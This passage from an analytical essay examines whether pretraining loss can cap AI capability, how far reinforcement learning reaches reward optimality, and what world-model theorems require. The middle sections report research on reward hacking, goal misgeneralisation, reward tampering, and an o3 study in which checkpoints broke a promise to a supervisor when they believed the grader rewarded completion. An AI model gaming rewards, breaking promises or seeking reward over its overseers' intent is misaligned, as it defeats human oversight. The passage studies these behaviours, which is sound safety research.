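Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees problems with using it to set a limit. The most important is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

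oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives its examples. They compare the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

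o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and GPT-4o is not. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. A columnist on the Chinese site Sina, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, draws the practical consequence that a limit on loss could stop a weaker model and let a stronger one through. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

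The same table also contains evidence for Pachocki's view. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Better prediction seems to go with better performance when post-training is roughly similar.

These pairs also do not quite show that two networks can predict equally well and perform differently, because the losses were measured on the base models and the scores on the finished products. Reinforcement learning turns a base model into a different network, which may well be worse at predicting ordinary text. So the examples show that a base model's loss does not determine how well developers can make it perform later. One possible reason is coverage, since a base model may already give good responses enough probability for later training to find them and make them common. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*,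 similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. He also stresses that log-perplexity measures prediction and not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

### Progress at a fixed perplexity

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates how much of the overall progress in models with publicly downloadable parameters has come without lower loss, which a few pairs of models can't show. The sample is 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It includes every reasoning model with a known base model and a score on the Epoch index, except one that was too large for the available machine.

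Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text from after the models' training data ended, and then fitted a linear formula:

$$\text{score}=a+b\times\text{log-perplexity of base model}+c\times\text{release date}$$

The coefficient $c$, the yearly gain among models whose base models predict equally well, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The full formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

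If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this is far from certain. The leading companies' models are closed, and under a cap, they could improve only through post-training and extra computation when answering.

The second doubt seems to me an especially serious methodological problem, because the regression describes developers who were free to improve both stages. Under a cap, they would presumably move money and researchers into post-training, which could push the yearly gain above 6.9 points. This is close to another of Kaplan's objections, that a limit would steer development towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route. But the yearly gain might also shrink, if post-training ran into diminishing returns once base models stopped improving. We can't tell from the 19 models which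 effect would be larger. The coefficient on release date also reflects every improvement over time that the loss does not capture, including any in the base models.

Ivanov's yearly gain and the table above use different indices, so it would be a mistake to combine them and conclude, for example, that the step from GPT-4o to o3 was worth three years of progress at fixed loss. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how the indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the higher end.

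### Changing the loss without changing the ability

A limit on loss would give companies a reason to make their models look like worse predictors than they are. Ivanov and Larsen et al. both give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token that contains a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its log-perplexity infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, because it can nearly always choose other words.

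An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a smaller increase could be harder to spot. Suppose one token in 500 contains a Z, and a company trains its model to make each of these tokens a million times less likely than it should be. This adds $\ln(10^6)/500$, or 0.028 nats, to the average loss. Giving the freed probability to other tokens can lower the loss by about 0.002 nats. The net increase of 0.026 nats is almost as large as the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

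Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch the cruder tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They are less sure that everyone would agree on what counts as gaming, because a company might have honest reasons to train on a different objective, such as predicting several tokens at once or filling in gaps, which would change what its next-token loss means. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most other measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its model's predictions on the test text.

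Even when no one intends to deceive, the average loss per token depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each predict a passage with a total loss of 900 nats. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the average losses are 0.90 and 0.69 nats per token. The second model would appear to have reached the range in which Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit per token would be unfair to them. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Kaplan's comparison is more cautious. According to oaoage, each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the two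 curves are comparable. OpenAI's own curve may have a similar problem, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and, as Mowshowitz notes, the graph may not correct for it.

A more basic difficulty is the choice of test text. OpenAI measured all 13 models on code from its own codebase. But each model learned from a different mixture of data, so each has its own population loss. The published figure is instead the expected loss on the distribution of OpenAI's code, which may be closer to the training data of some models than of others. Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises.

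For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did not use loss to compare models trained on different datasets. They combined the standard training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, trained small models on the combinations, and compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training use computing power 12 times as efficiently, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most progress in their experiments therefore came from changes in data, which make losses on a fixed text hard to compare.

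Ivanov's results partly answer Ord's objection. He measured perplexity on three mixtures of text, one from the web, one of code and one from miscellaneous sources. The three measurements correlated strongly, and his estimate hardly depended on which he used. However, perplexities on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly, and OpenAI's curve is based on only one dataset.

### From average loss to a single task

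Training models under controlled conditions avoids some of these problems, but the link between loss and performance on particular tasks remains irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as pretraining loss falls. They found a predictable, roughly linear trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly or followed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could also alter the trend completely.

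Averages over many tasks are smoother because such irregularities partly cancel out. This helps explain how Ivanov could fit a broad index so closely, even though the same approach would fail on many benchmarks a user might care about.

The relationship between loss and task performance is irregular partly because a few tokens often decide whether an answer is right. Suppose that a solution has 500 tokens, only five of which require insight, and that the model's loss is 2 nats on each of those five. If its loss on each falls to 0.5 nats, its average loss over the whole solution drops by only 0.015 nats, but its chance of getting all five right rises from 0.005% to 8%. An equal drop in average loss from better predictions of punctuation or variable names might not change the success rate at all. The loss on the tokens that decide an answer should therefore be a much better guide to accuracy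 than the average loss over all tokens.

Even that loss is not enough to predict accuracy on multiple-choice tests, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the difficulty of prediction to this dependence. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and its closest rival 0.01, with the rest of the probability on text that is not among the options, so it picks the right answer. After more training, the two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.04. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 to 3.5 nats, but the model now picks the wrong one. To forecast accuracy, a researcher therefore also has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers, and those probabilities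 fluctuate a good deal as models grow.

### Better base models that are harder to improve

GPT-4o and o3 had different post-training. A cleaner test is to give the same post-training to two base models with different losses. Springer, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), using saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion.

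They called this catastrophic overtraining, and explained it by a growing sensitivity of the parameters. As pretraining goes on, a change of a given size to the parameters does more damage to what the network has learned. Fine-tuning is one such change, but adding random noise has a similar effect, so the problem does not come only from a bad choice of fine-tuning data. For small random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each parameter, the average damage is approximately

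$$\mathbb E\big[L(\theta+\delta)\big]-L(\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L(\theta)$$

The trace on the right is the sum of the loss's curvature along each parameter. It is smaller in flat regions of the loss surface, where small parameter changes have little effect on the loss, than in sharp ones. Two networks can have the same loss but very different traces.

The effect is real, but it is hard to tell how widely it applies. OLMo-1B was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the 40 or so in the earlier example of a network with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Small models that companies train to be cheap to run come much closer to OLMo-1B's ratio. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. A 2% drop in performance is also small compared with the gains that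 reinforcement learning has brought at equal prediction loss. Still, the result is a direct counterexample to the assumption that a better predictor is always a better starting point.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) had already linked flatness to task performance among networks with equal loss in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used simplified datasets on which networks could reach the lowest possible loss. They then produced networks that all had this minimal loss but performed differently on later tasks, by training for longer after the loss had stopped falling, using larger networks or changing the training algorithm. The flatter networks tended to do better. The paper also proved that the ordinary random noise in stochastic gradient descent favours flatter solutions, and that in one artificial language the flattest solution is the one that transfers to later tasks.

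This is stronger evidence in one respect than any comparison of commercial models. The networks were at the population optimum, so they gave the same probabilities on every input that occurs in pretraining. Any difference in how well they learned a later task had to come from how they computed those probabilities, or from their behaviour on inputs that never occurred in pretraining.

Longer training helped in the 2022 study and did harm in the 2025 study, plausibly because the loss had already reached its minimum in the first but was still falling in the second. In the 2022 experiments, further training could only move a network among solutions with the same loss, and the noise moved it towards flatter ones. In the 2025 study, OLMo-1B may have had to use its limited number of parameters in an increasingly delicate way to keep lowering its loss. The loss of large commercial models is also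 still falling, as OLMo-1B's was.

### How much weight the correlation can bear

Loss and task performance have improved together over the years, but so have computing power, data, post-training and the tools that models can use. A correlation across successive models can't separate the effects of these changes. The evidence best supports the fairly narrow claim that, among models with similar post-training, lower loss on the same test text usually goes with a higher average score over many tasks. The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 fits this, and Kaplan accepts something close to it when he recommends using loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

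A model's loss doesn't show whether it can do a particular task, and two models with equal losses may not be about equally capable. A fall in loss also doesn't show that performance has moved a corresponding distance towards the task optimum. Even a perfect correlation between loss and performance would only let us rank models. It would not show how much reward the best possible policy could earn, just as the loss curve doesn't show the irreducible loss.

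Researchers disagree most about what will produce the next large gains. Pachocki expects them to come mainly from better prediction. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Ivanov's regression falls between these views, with about half of recent progress occurring at a fixed perplexity. Researchers could test the question more decisively by applying each of several post-training recipes to base models with a wide range of losses. This would show how the effect of lower loss compares with that of better post-training, and whether a better base model makes post-training more effective.

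## Does training on reward produce reward-optimal behaviour?

Reinforcement learning made o3 much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss. Because this kind of training makes rewarded actions more likely, people often describe its products as reward maximisers. That description could refer to any of four quantities. Each is an average of the return, which is the total reward $R(\tau)$ that a policy π collects in one episode τ (one attempt at a task). Suppose that a company trains a model to repair software and gives it a reward of 1 whenever a set of tests passes:

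| | What it averages over | Formula | Repair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled return | The $n$ episodes run in training | $\frac1n\sum_i R(\tau_i)$ | 0.99 |
| Training return | All episodes that the training environments $E$ could produce | $\mathbb E_{E,\pi}[R(\tau)]$ | 0.96 |
| Deployment return | Episodes in use, under the same reward | $\mathbb E_{Q,\pi}[R(\tau)]$ | 0.80 |
| Intended return | Episodes in use, under the reward $R^\circ$ that the designers wanted | $\mathbb E_{Q,\pi}[R^\circ(\tau)]$ | 0.60 |

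In this invented example, the model passed the tests in 198 of its last 200 practice episodes and would pass them in 96% of all the exercises the company could have set. Customers' code is less familiar, so the model passes only 80% of the time there, and a quarter of the repairs that pass don't fix the fault. The sampled return estimates the training return much as the training loss estimates the population loss. However, the policy generates its own sample, so the sample contains no data on actions the policy never takes.

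### What convergence proofs require

Proofs that reinforcement learning finds an optimum concern the training return. The classic proof, by Watkins and Dayan in 1992, covers tabular Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each for the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After every step, it moves one entry towards the reward $r$ it has just received plus its best estimate for the next situation $s'$:

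$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha_k\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With finitely many situations and actions and bounded rewards, the table converges to the true values under two conditions. The algorithm must try every action in every situation infinitely often, and the step sizes $\alpha_k$ for each entry must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Step sizes of $1/k$ meet the second condition. With step sizes of $1/(k+1)^2$, half of an entry's initial error would remain forever, even if its target never changed. With a constant step size, random rewards would keep the estimates fluctuating.

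Training a large language model falls far short of these conditions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ different answers of 500 tokens, so no training run can try them all. Training also cannot correct one entry at a time, because all situations share the same parameters and improving the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another.

Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly:

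$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. On average, this update follows the gradient of the training return. But the return of a deep network is not concave in its parameters, so the general theory guarantees at most convergence to a point where the gradient vanishes, and training often stops before reaching one. As the policy becomes more deterministic, it also tries fewer alternatives, whereas the proof for Q-learning requires that every action keeps being tried.

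### The better action that is never tried

Suppose a policy can choose between a familiar method that always earns 0.5 and a better one that always earns 1, and it initially chooses the better method with a probability of one in a million. In 100,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that it never tries the better method. Its record then shows a steady 0.5, and an observer could not tell from that record that the policy is missing half of the available reward.

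The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this effect under GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to the share of responses that show it, multiplied by their average advantage. If no response shows the behaviour, it gains no weight, however large the reward would have been.

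Learning can be slow even when it doesn't depend on which methods happen to be sampled. Suppose the trainers could compute the exact expected gradient for the two methods, and the policy has one adjustable score for each. With a step size of 0.1, the better method's probability would take about 10 million steps to rise from one in a million to one half. Starting from one in a hundred, it would take about 1,100 steps. The policy does converge to the optimum in this small problem, but a training run could easily end before it gets there.

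Early bad luck can also make a learner settle on a worse option. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes the "hot stove effect", the tendency to neglect an option after one bad outcome. If the better method fails one time in ten, a learner that tries each method once and then always picks the one with the higher average will permanently abandon the better method in a tenth of cases. The proof for Q-learning therefore requires endless exploration, and theorems about optimal policies, including those about power-seeking, do not automatically apply to a policy just because it has finished training.

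### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can achieve the highest possible return in training and still get a poor return in deployment under the same reward function. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It was still good at jumping over obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels, but its apparent goal of reaching the coin had not.

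Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not have favoured one over the other, however much the agent explored those levels. The usual remedy is to add levels in which running right does not lead to the coin, but designers have to guess which unwanted rule the agent might learn. Researchers have since trained agents with more than 100 pipelines and tested each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether they can predict from the pipeline alone which goal an agent will appear to pursue.

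### Too much of an imperfect reward

The reward function in CoinRun was correct, but language models often train on a reward that only approximates what people want, such as the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against such a score. The study used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

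They described the gold score by simple formulas in $d$, the square root of the divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning, the gains were approximately

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where α and β are constants that differ between the two methods. To take an invented case, let α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N sampling. The gold score then peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses by the proxy score. At $d=4$, or about 24 million responses, the whole gain has disappeared. A policy at the proxy's optimum would have gone much further still. Larger proxy models postponed the decline, but the experiment measures failure against a gold model and not against people, whose judgements may differ from any reward model's in other ways.

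Replacing a learned score with a programmed check does not solve the problem if the check has a loophole. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate flaws, including misleading proxy metrics and an opportunity to tamper with the reward. Models trained on them often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. With such flaws, a high training return shows that a model did well under the rule as written, but may also be a sign that it failed to do what the trainers intended.

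### Earning reward and aiming at it

The discussion so far has used reward to score behaviour. Whether the trained system itself aims at reward is a separate question. A policy that has memorised a game's winning moves earns the maximum reward without any concept of reward, and a policy that tries to please its grader can earn very little if it is wrong about what the grader wants.

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained policy. In the policy-gradient update, reward enters only through $A$, which scales a change to the parameters. The policy need not observe the reward. A high reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action. In CoinRun, that was a tendency to run right. A policy's goals therefore depend on which computations were present during training and happened to lead to reward. Turner concluded that a reward function does not by itself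 describe the goals of the system it trains, and predicted that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that mainly value the reward signal for its own sake.

The limits of exploration support this prediction. A policy that has never tampered with its reward has never been reinforced for doing so. If it has learned another goal, such as picking up litter, it also has a reason not to start tampering, because the resulting updates could change that goal.

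One reply is that training should gradually favour a policy that aims at reward. If a system understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will get more reward than trying to complete the task, whenever the two lead to different actions. This is a serious argument, but it depends on training including episodes in which the actions differ and the policy tries the one with the higher reward.

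Another reply is based on systems that learn how to learn. Suppose that a policy repeatedly chooses between two levers, and that the better lever occasionally changes without warning. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the lever that is better at first, and keeps pulling it after a change until further training corrects it. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as inputs can be trained to switch without any further change to its parameters. If the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, each failure multiplies the odds that the levers have changed by four. If the chance of a change was 1% to begin with, an ideal player would switch after four failures in a row. Training has thus produced a policy that has a model of the levers and uses it to obtain reward, although the training algorithm contains no such model.

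Some systems also plan explicitly, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, which searches for moves with the highest predicted chance of winning and is rewarded for winning during training. Turner limited the 2022 argument to model-free policy gradients, which do not include this kind of search. The recurrent network is a harder case for that argument because model-free policy gradients can train it. These examples show that trained policies can aim at reward, but they do not contradict Turner's point that being trained on reward does not by definition make a policy aim at it.

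When language models began to cheat on tests, many people took this as evidence against Turner's prediction. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. Hard-coding the expected answers to a set of tests is an unintended solution to the task as specified. Rewriting the scoring program, or searching for the input that gets the highest score from it, is an attempt to increase the reward signal itself. Turner's prediction concerned only this second aim. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

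Turner now thinks reward-directed systems are more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a policy acquires its goals before it learns what reward is. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about machines that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that is already present.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, taking unintended actions that earn high reward, from reward-seeking, working out what would earn high reward and acting on it. An agent that spun in circles for points in a boat-racing game was reward-hacking, though it had no concept of reward. A model that decides against hard-coding a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, though it behaves as its designers intended.

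### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a reward-seeker behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour, its ordinary behaviour can't reveal its aim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark's team from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, about an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. One copy of the model trained on these documents, and a second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If $f$ is a style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

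$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other authority prefers its opposite. Setting the two against each other matters. In preliminary experiments that described only one authority's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it, so a model could adopt the grader's style in order to please the user.

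The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint in 36 ways, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while those between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain for some pairings on more realistic programming exercises.

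A second experiment created a conflict between honesty and completing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task then turned out to require it. Half of the fine-tuned copies had learned that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other half had learned the reverse.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
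|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at about the same high rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader wants completion did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader wants honesty made it almost stop breaking its promise. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which would explain why the early checkpoint broke fewer promises in both conditions than it had before reading them.

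The measurement passed some reasonable checks. When the team trained models to please one particular authority, the largest gaps were mostly for that authority, although a model trained to please users still favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. After Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to hack its reward, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15 after the same kind of training.

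The results are good evidence that o3's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They do not show that o3 is a reward optimiser by Turner's standard. Such a model would reliably choose reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward, and would try to influence the reward signal itself. Breaking the promise finished the task, so the results do not show o3 choosing reward over finishing the task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which part of o3's training was responsible.

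Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, thinks reward-seeking is common in current models and blames it for an incident in which models hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Training had presumably never rewarded this, so Meinke infers that the models decided to do it by reasoning about how to score well. If so, models that seek reward in general can behave in ways that no one would predict from a list of the actions that training rewarded.

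### Which traits does training spread?

Whether reward-seeking grows depends on what it competes with. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

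A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model has a separate rule of thumb for each environment, each with a starting weight of 1 in 100, and a general habit of working out what the grader will reward, with a starting weight of 1 in 100,000. Each update strengthens both the general habit and the rule for that environment by 1%. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, the rule is still 1,000 times as strong as the habit. If the 1,000 updates are instead split evenly across ten environments, each rule receives only 100 of them, while the habit receives all 1,000 and becomes nearly eight times as strong as any rule. *Physics of RL* presents an earlier toy model in which enough diversity can similarly make reward-seeking dominant, even when its starting probability is very low.

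The calculation assumes that the habit works equally well everywhere and has no drawbacks, but thinking about the grader may use up tokens or cause mistakes. Variety would also favour a general habit of doing what the user wants, provided the grader rewards it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a larger family of motivations that training could favour equally, so even perfect knowledge of the reward would not be enough to predict which one a model acquires. A motivation also has to occur before reward can strengthen it, so *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* recommends attending to what models explore as well as what trainers reward.

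Traits can also spread without causing any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If $z$ measures a trait and $w$ is the weight that selection gives to each response, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb E[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes in the trait itself from one round to the next. Suppose that 20% of responses mention the grader and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the others average 0.5. If selection weights responses in proportion to their reward and nothing else changes, the share that mention the grader rises to 25.9%. The equation gives the same result whether mentioning the grader raises the reward or merely tends to accompany good answers.

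In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the paper tracked three internal features of a model during reinforcement learning. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which direction selection would move it, but not how far. The features soon levelled off while the share of correct answers kept rising. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise found, across 318 training runs, that predictions improved when they combined how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning with how much reward it earned. These results describe the direction of change from a given starting point, but don't establish where the optimum lies.

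### How good are agents at real work?

Tests on real jobs measure the intended return more closely than any training reward does. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

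For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks from their own jobs. All six models fell short of the standard the staff expect of an employee on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

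Neither figure measures regret, because both compare agents with people and nobody knows how well the best possible policy would do. Some freelance projects may have briefs too vague for any agent to reliably satisfy the client, so even the task optimum might score below 100%. On other projects, the best possible result may be far better than the professional's, but the index doesn't score it any higher, so an agent could match the professionals on every project and still be far from the optimum.

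## Which optimum do theorems about internal world models need?

According to several theorems, an agent that performs well enough must contain a world model that could be used to predict the effects of actions. The theorems use different definitions of good performance, so each requires the agent to be near a different optimum. Conant and Ashby published the oldest of these theorems in 1970 and used its conclusion as the paper's title, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

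### The good regulator theorem

A regulator observes the state of a system and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Their theorem is therefore about regulators that exactly minimise this entropy under one fixed distribution of states.

Conant and Ashby proved that at least one optimal regulator is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same response to the same state. A regulator that randomises produces a mixture of the outcome distributions of several deterministic regulators. The entropy of a mixture is never below the lowest entropy of its parts, so randomising cannot achieve lower entropy than the best deterministic regulator.

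Conant and Ashby called the deterministic rule a model of the system, but the rule can be constant. Suppose an open valve drains a tank completely, however much water flows in. If the valve is always open, the tank is always empty and the outcome has zero entropy. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this rule is a model of the inflow, even though it ignores the inflow. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, say that it takes some imagination to get the usual lesson from the actual theorem.

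Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) repairs the theorem by adding a delay and a choice of tasks. The regulator receives evidence about the system and stores information from it before it is given one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, a regulator that is optimal on all of them must store the full probability distribution over the system's states given that evidence.

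In the hypothetical town, for example, if an umbrella always costs 0.6, carrying it is best on both types of day, so the forecaster's memory can treat them as the same. If the cost is sometimes 0.8 and the forecaster learns the cost only later, the memory has to distinguish the two types. If any cost is possible, the memory has to store the chance of rain itself.

Optimality on a single task reveals much less about the environment, as Harwood, Faustino and Altair showed in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026). Suppose that an environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, that we know nothing about what each action does in each state, and that reward depends only on the state. Relabelling the actions in any one state gives an equally likely environment, so each of the $m^n$ policies that assign one action to each state is equally likely to be the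 optimal one. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

### Low regret under interventions

Richens and Everitt kept a single task and varied the environment, which consists of variables that influence one another. Their agent makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect the environment, and a known utility function scores the decision. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by fixing its value. A mixture applies one of several interventions, chosen with set probabilities.

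The theorem assumes that the agent, when told which mixture applies, has a regret of at most δ under every possible mixture. So the agent need not be exactly optimal, but the bound must hold in the worst case. In almost all environments where the best decision depends on the probabilities, the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect the utility, including which variables influence which and how strongly. The model is exact at δ = 0. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and the weakest causal links may be missing.

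The method is to find the mixture of interventions at which the best decision changes. Suppose the agent has to guess whether $Y$ is 0 or 1, and we want to know the probability that $Y$ is 1 after someone sets $X$ to 1. We set $X$ to 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise set $Y$ to 0. If the unknown probability is 80%, then $Y$ is 1 with probability $0.8q$. An optimal agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when this passes 0.5, which happens at $q=0.625$. We can then recover the 80% by dividing 0.5 by 0.625.

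Low population loss does not guarantee this kind of robustness. Richens and Everitt's example is a classifier whose labels cause its features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a rash appears in 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A network with zero excess loss assigns a patient without a rash a 1.2% chance of having the disease. Now a clinic gives every patient a cream that removes the rash. If the disease causes the rash, 10% of these patients are ill, but if the rash causes the disease, only 1.2% are. The original data fit both explanations equally well, so even a network that predicts that data perfectly may lack the information needed to tell which figure is right.

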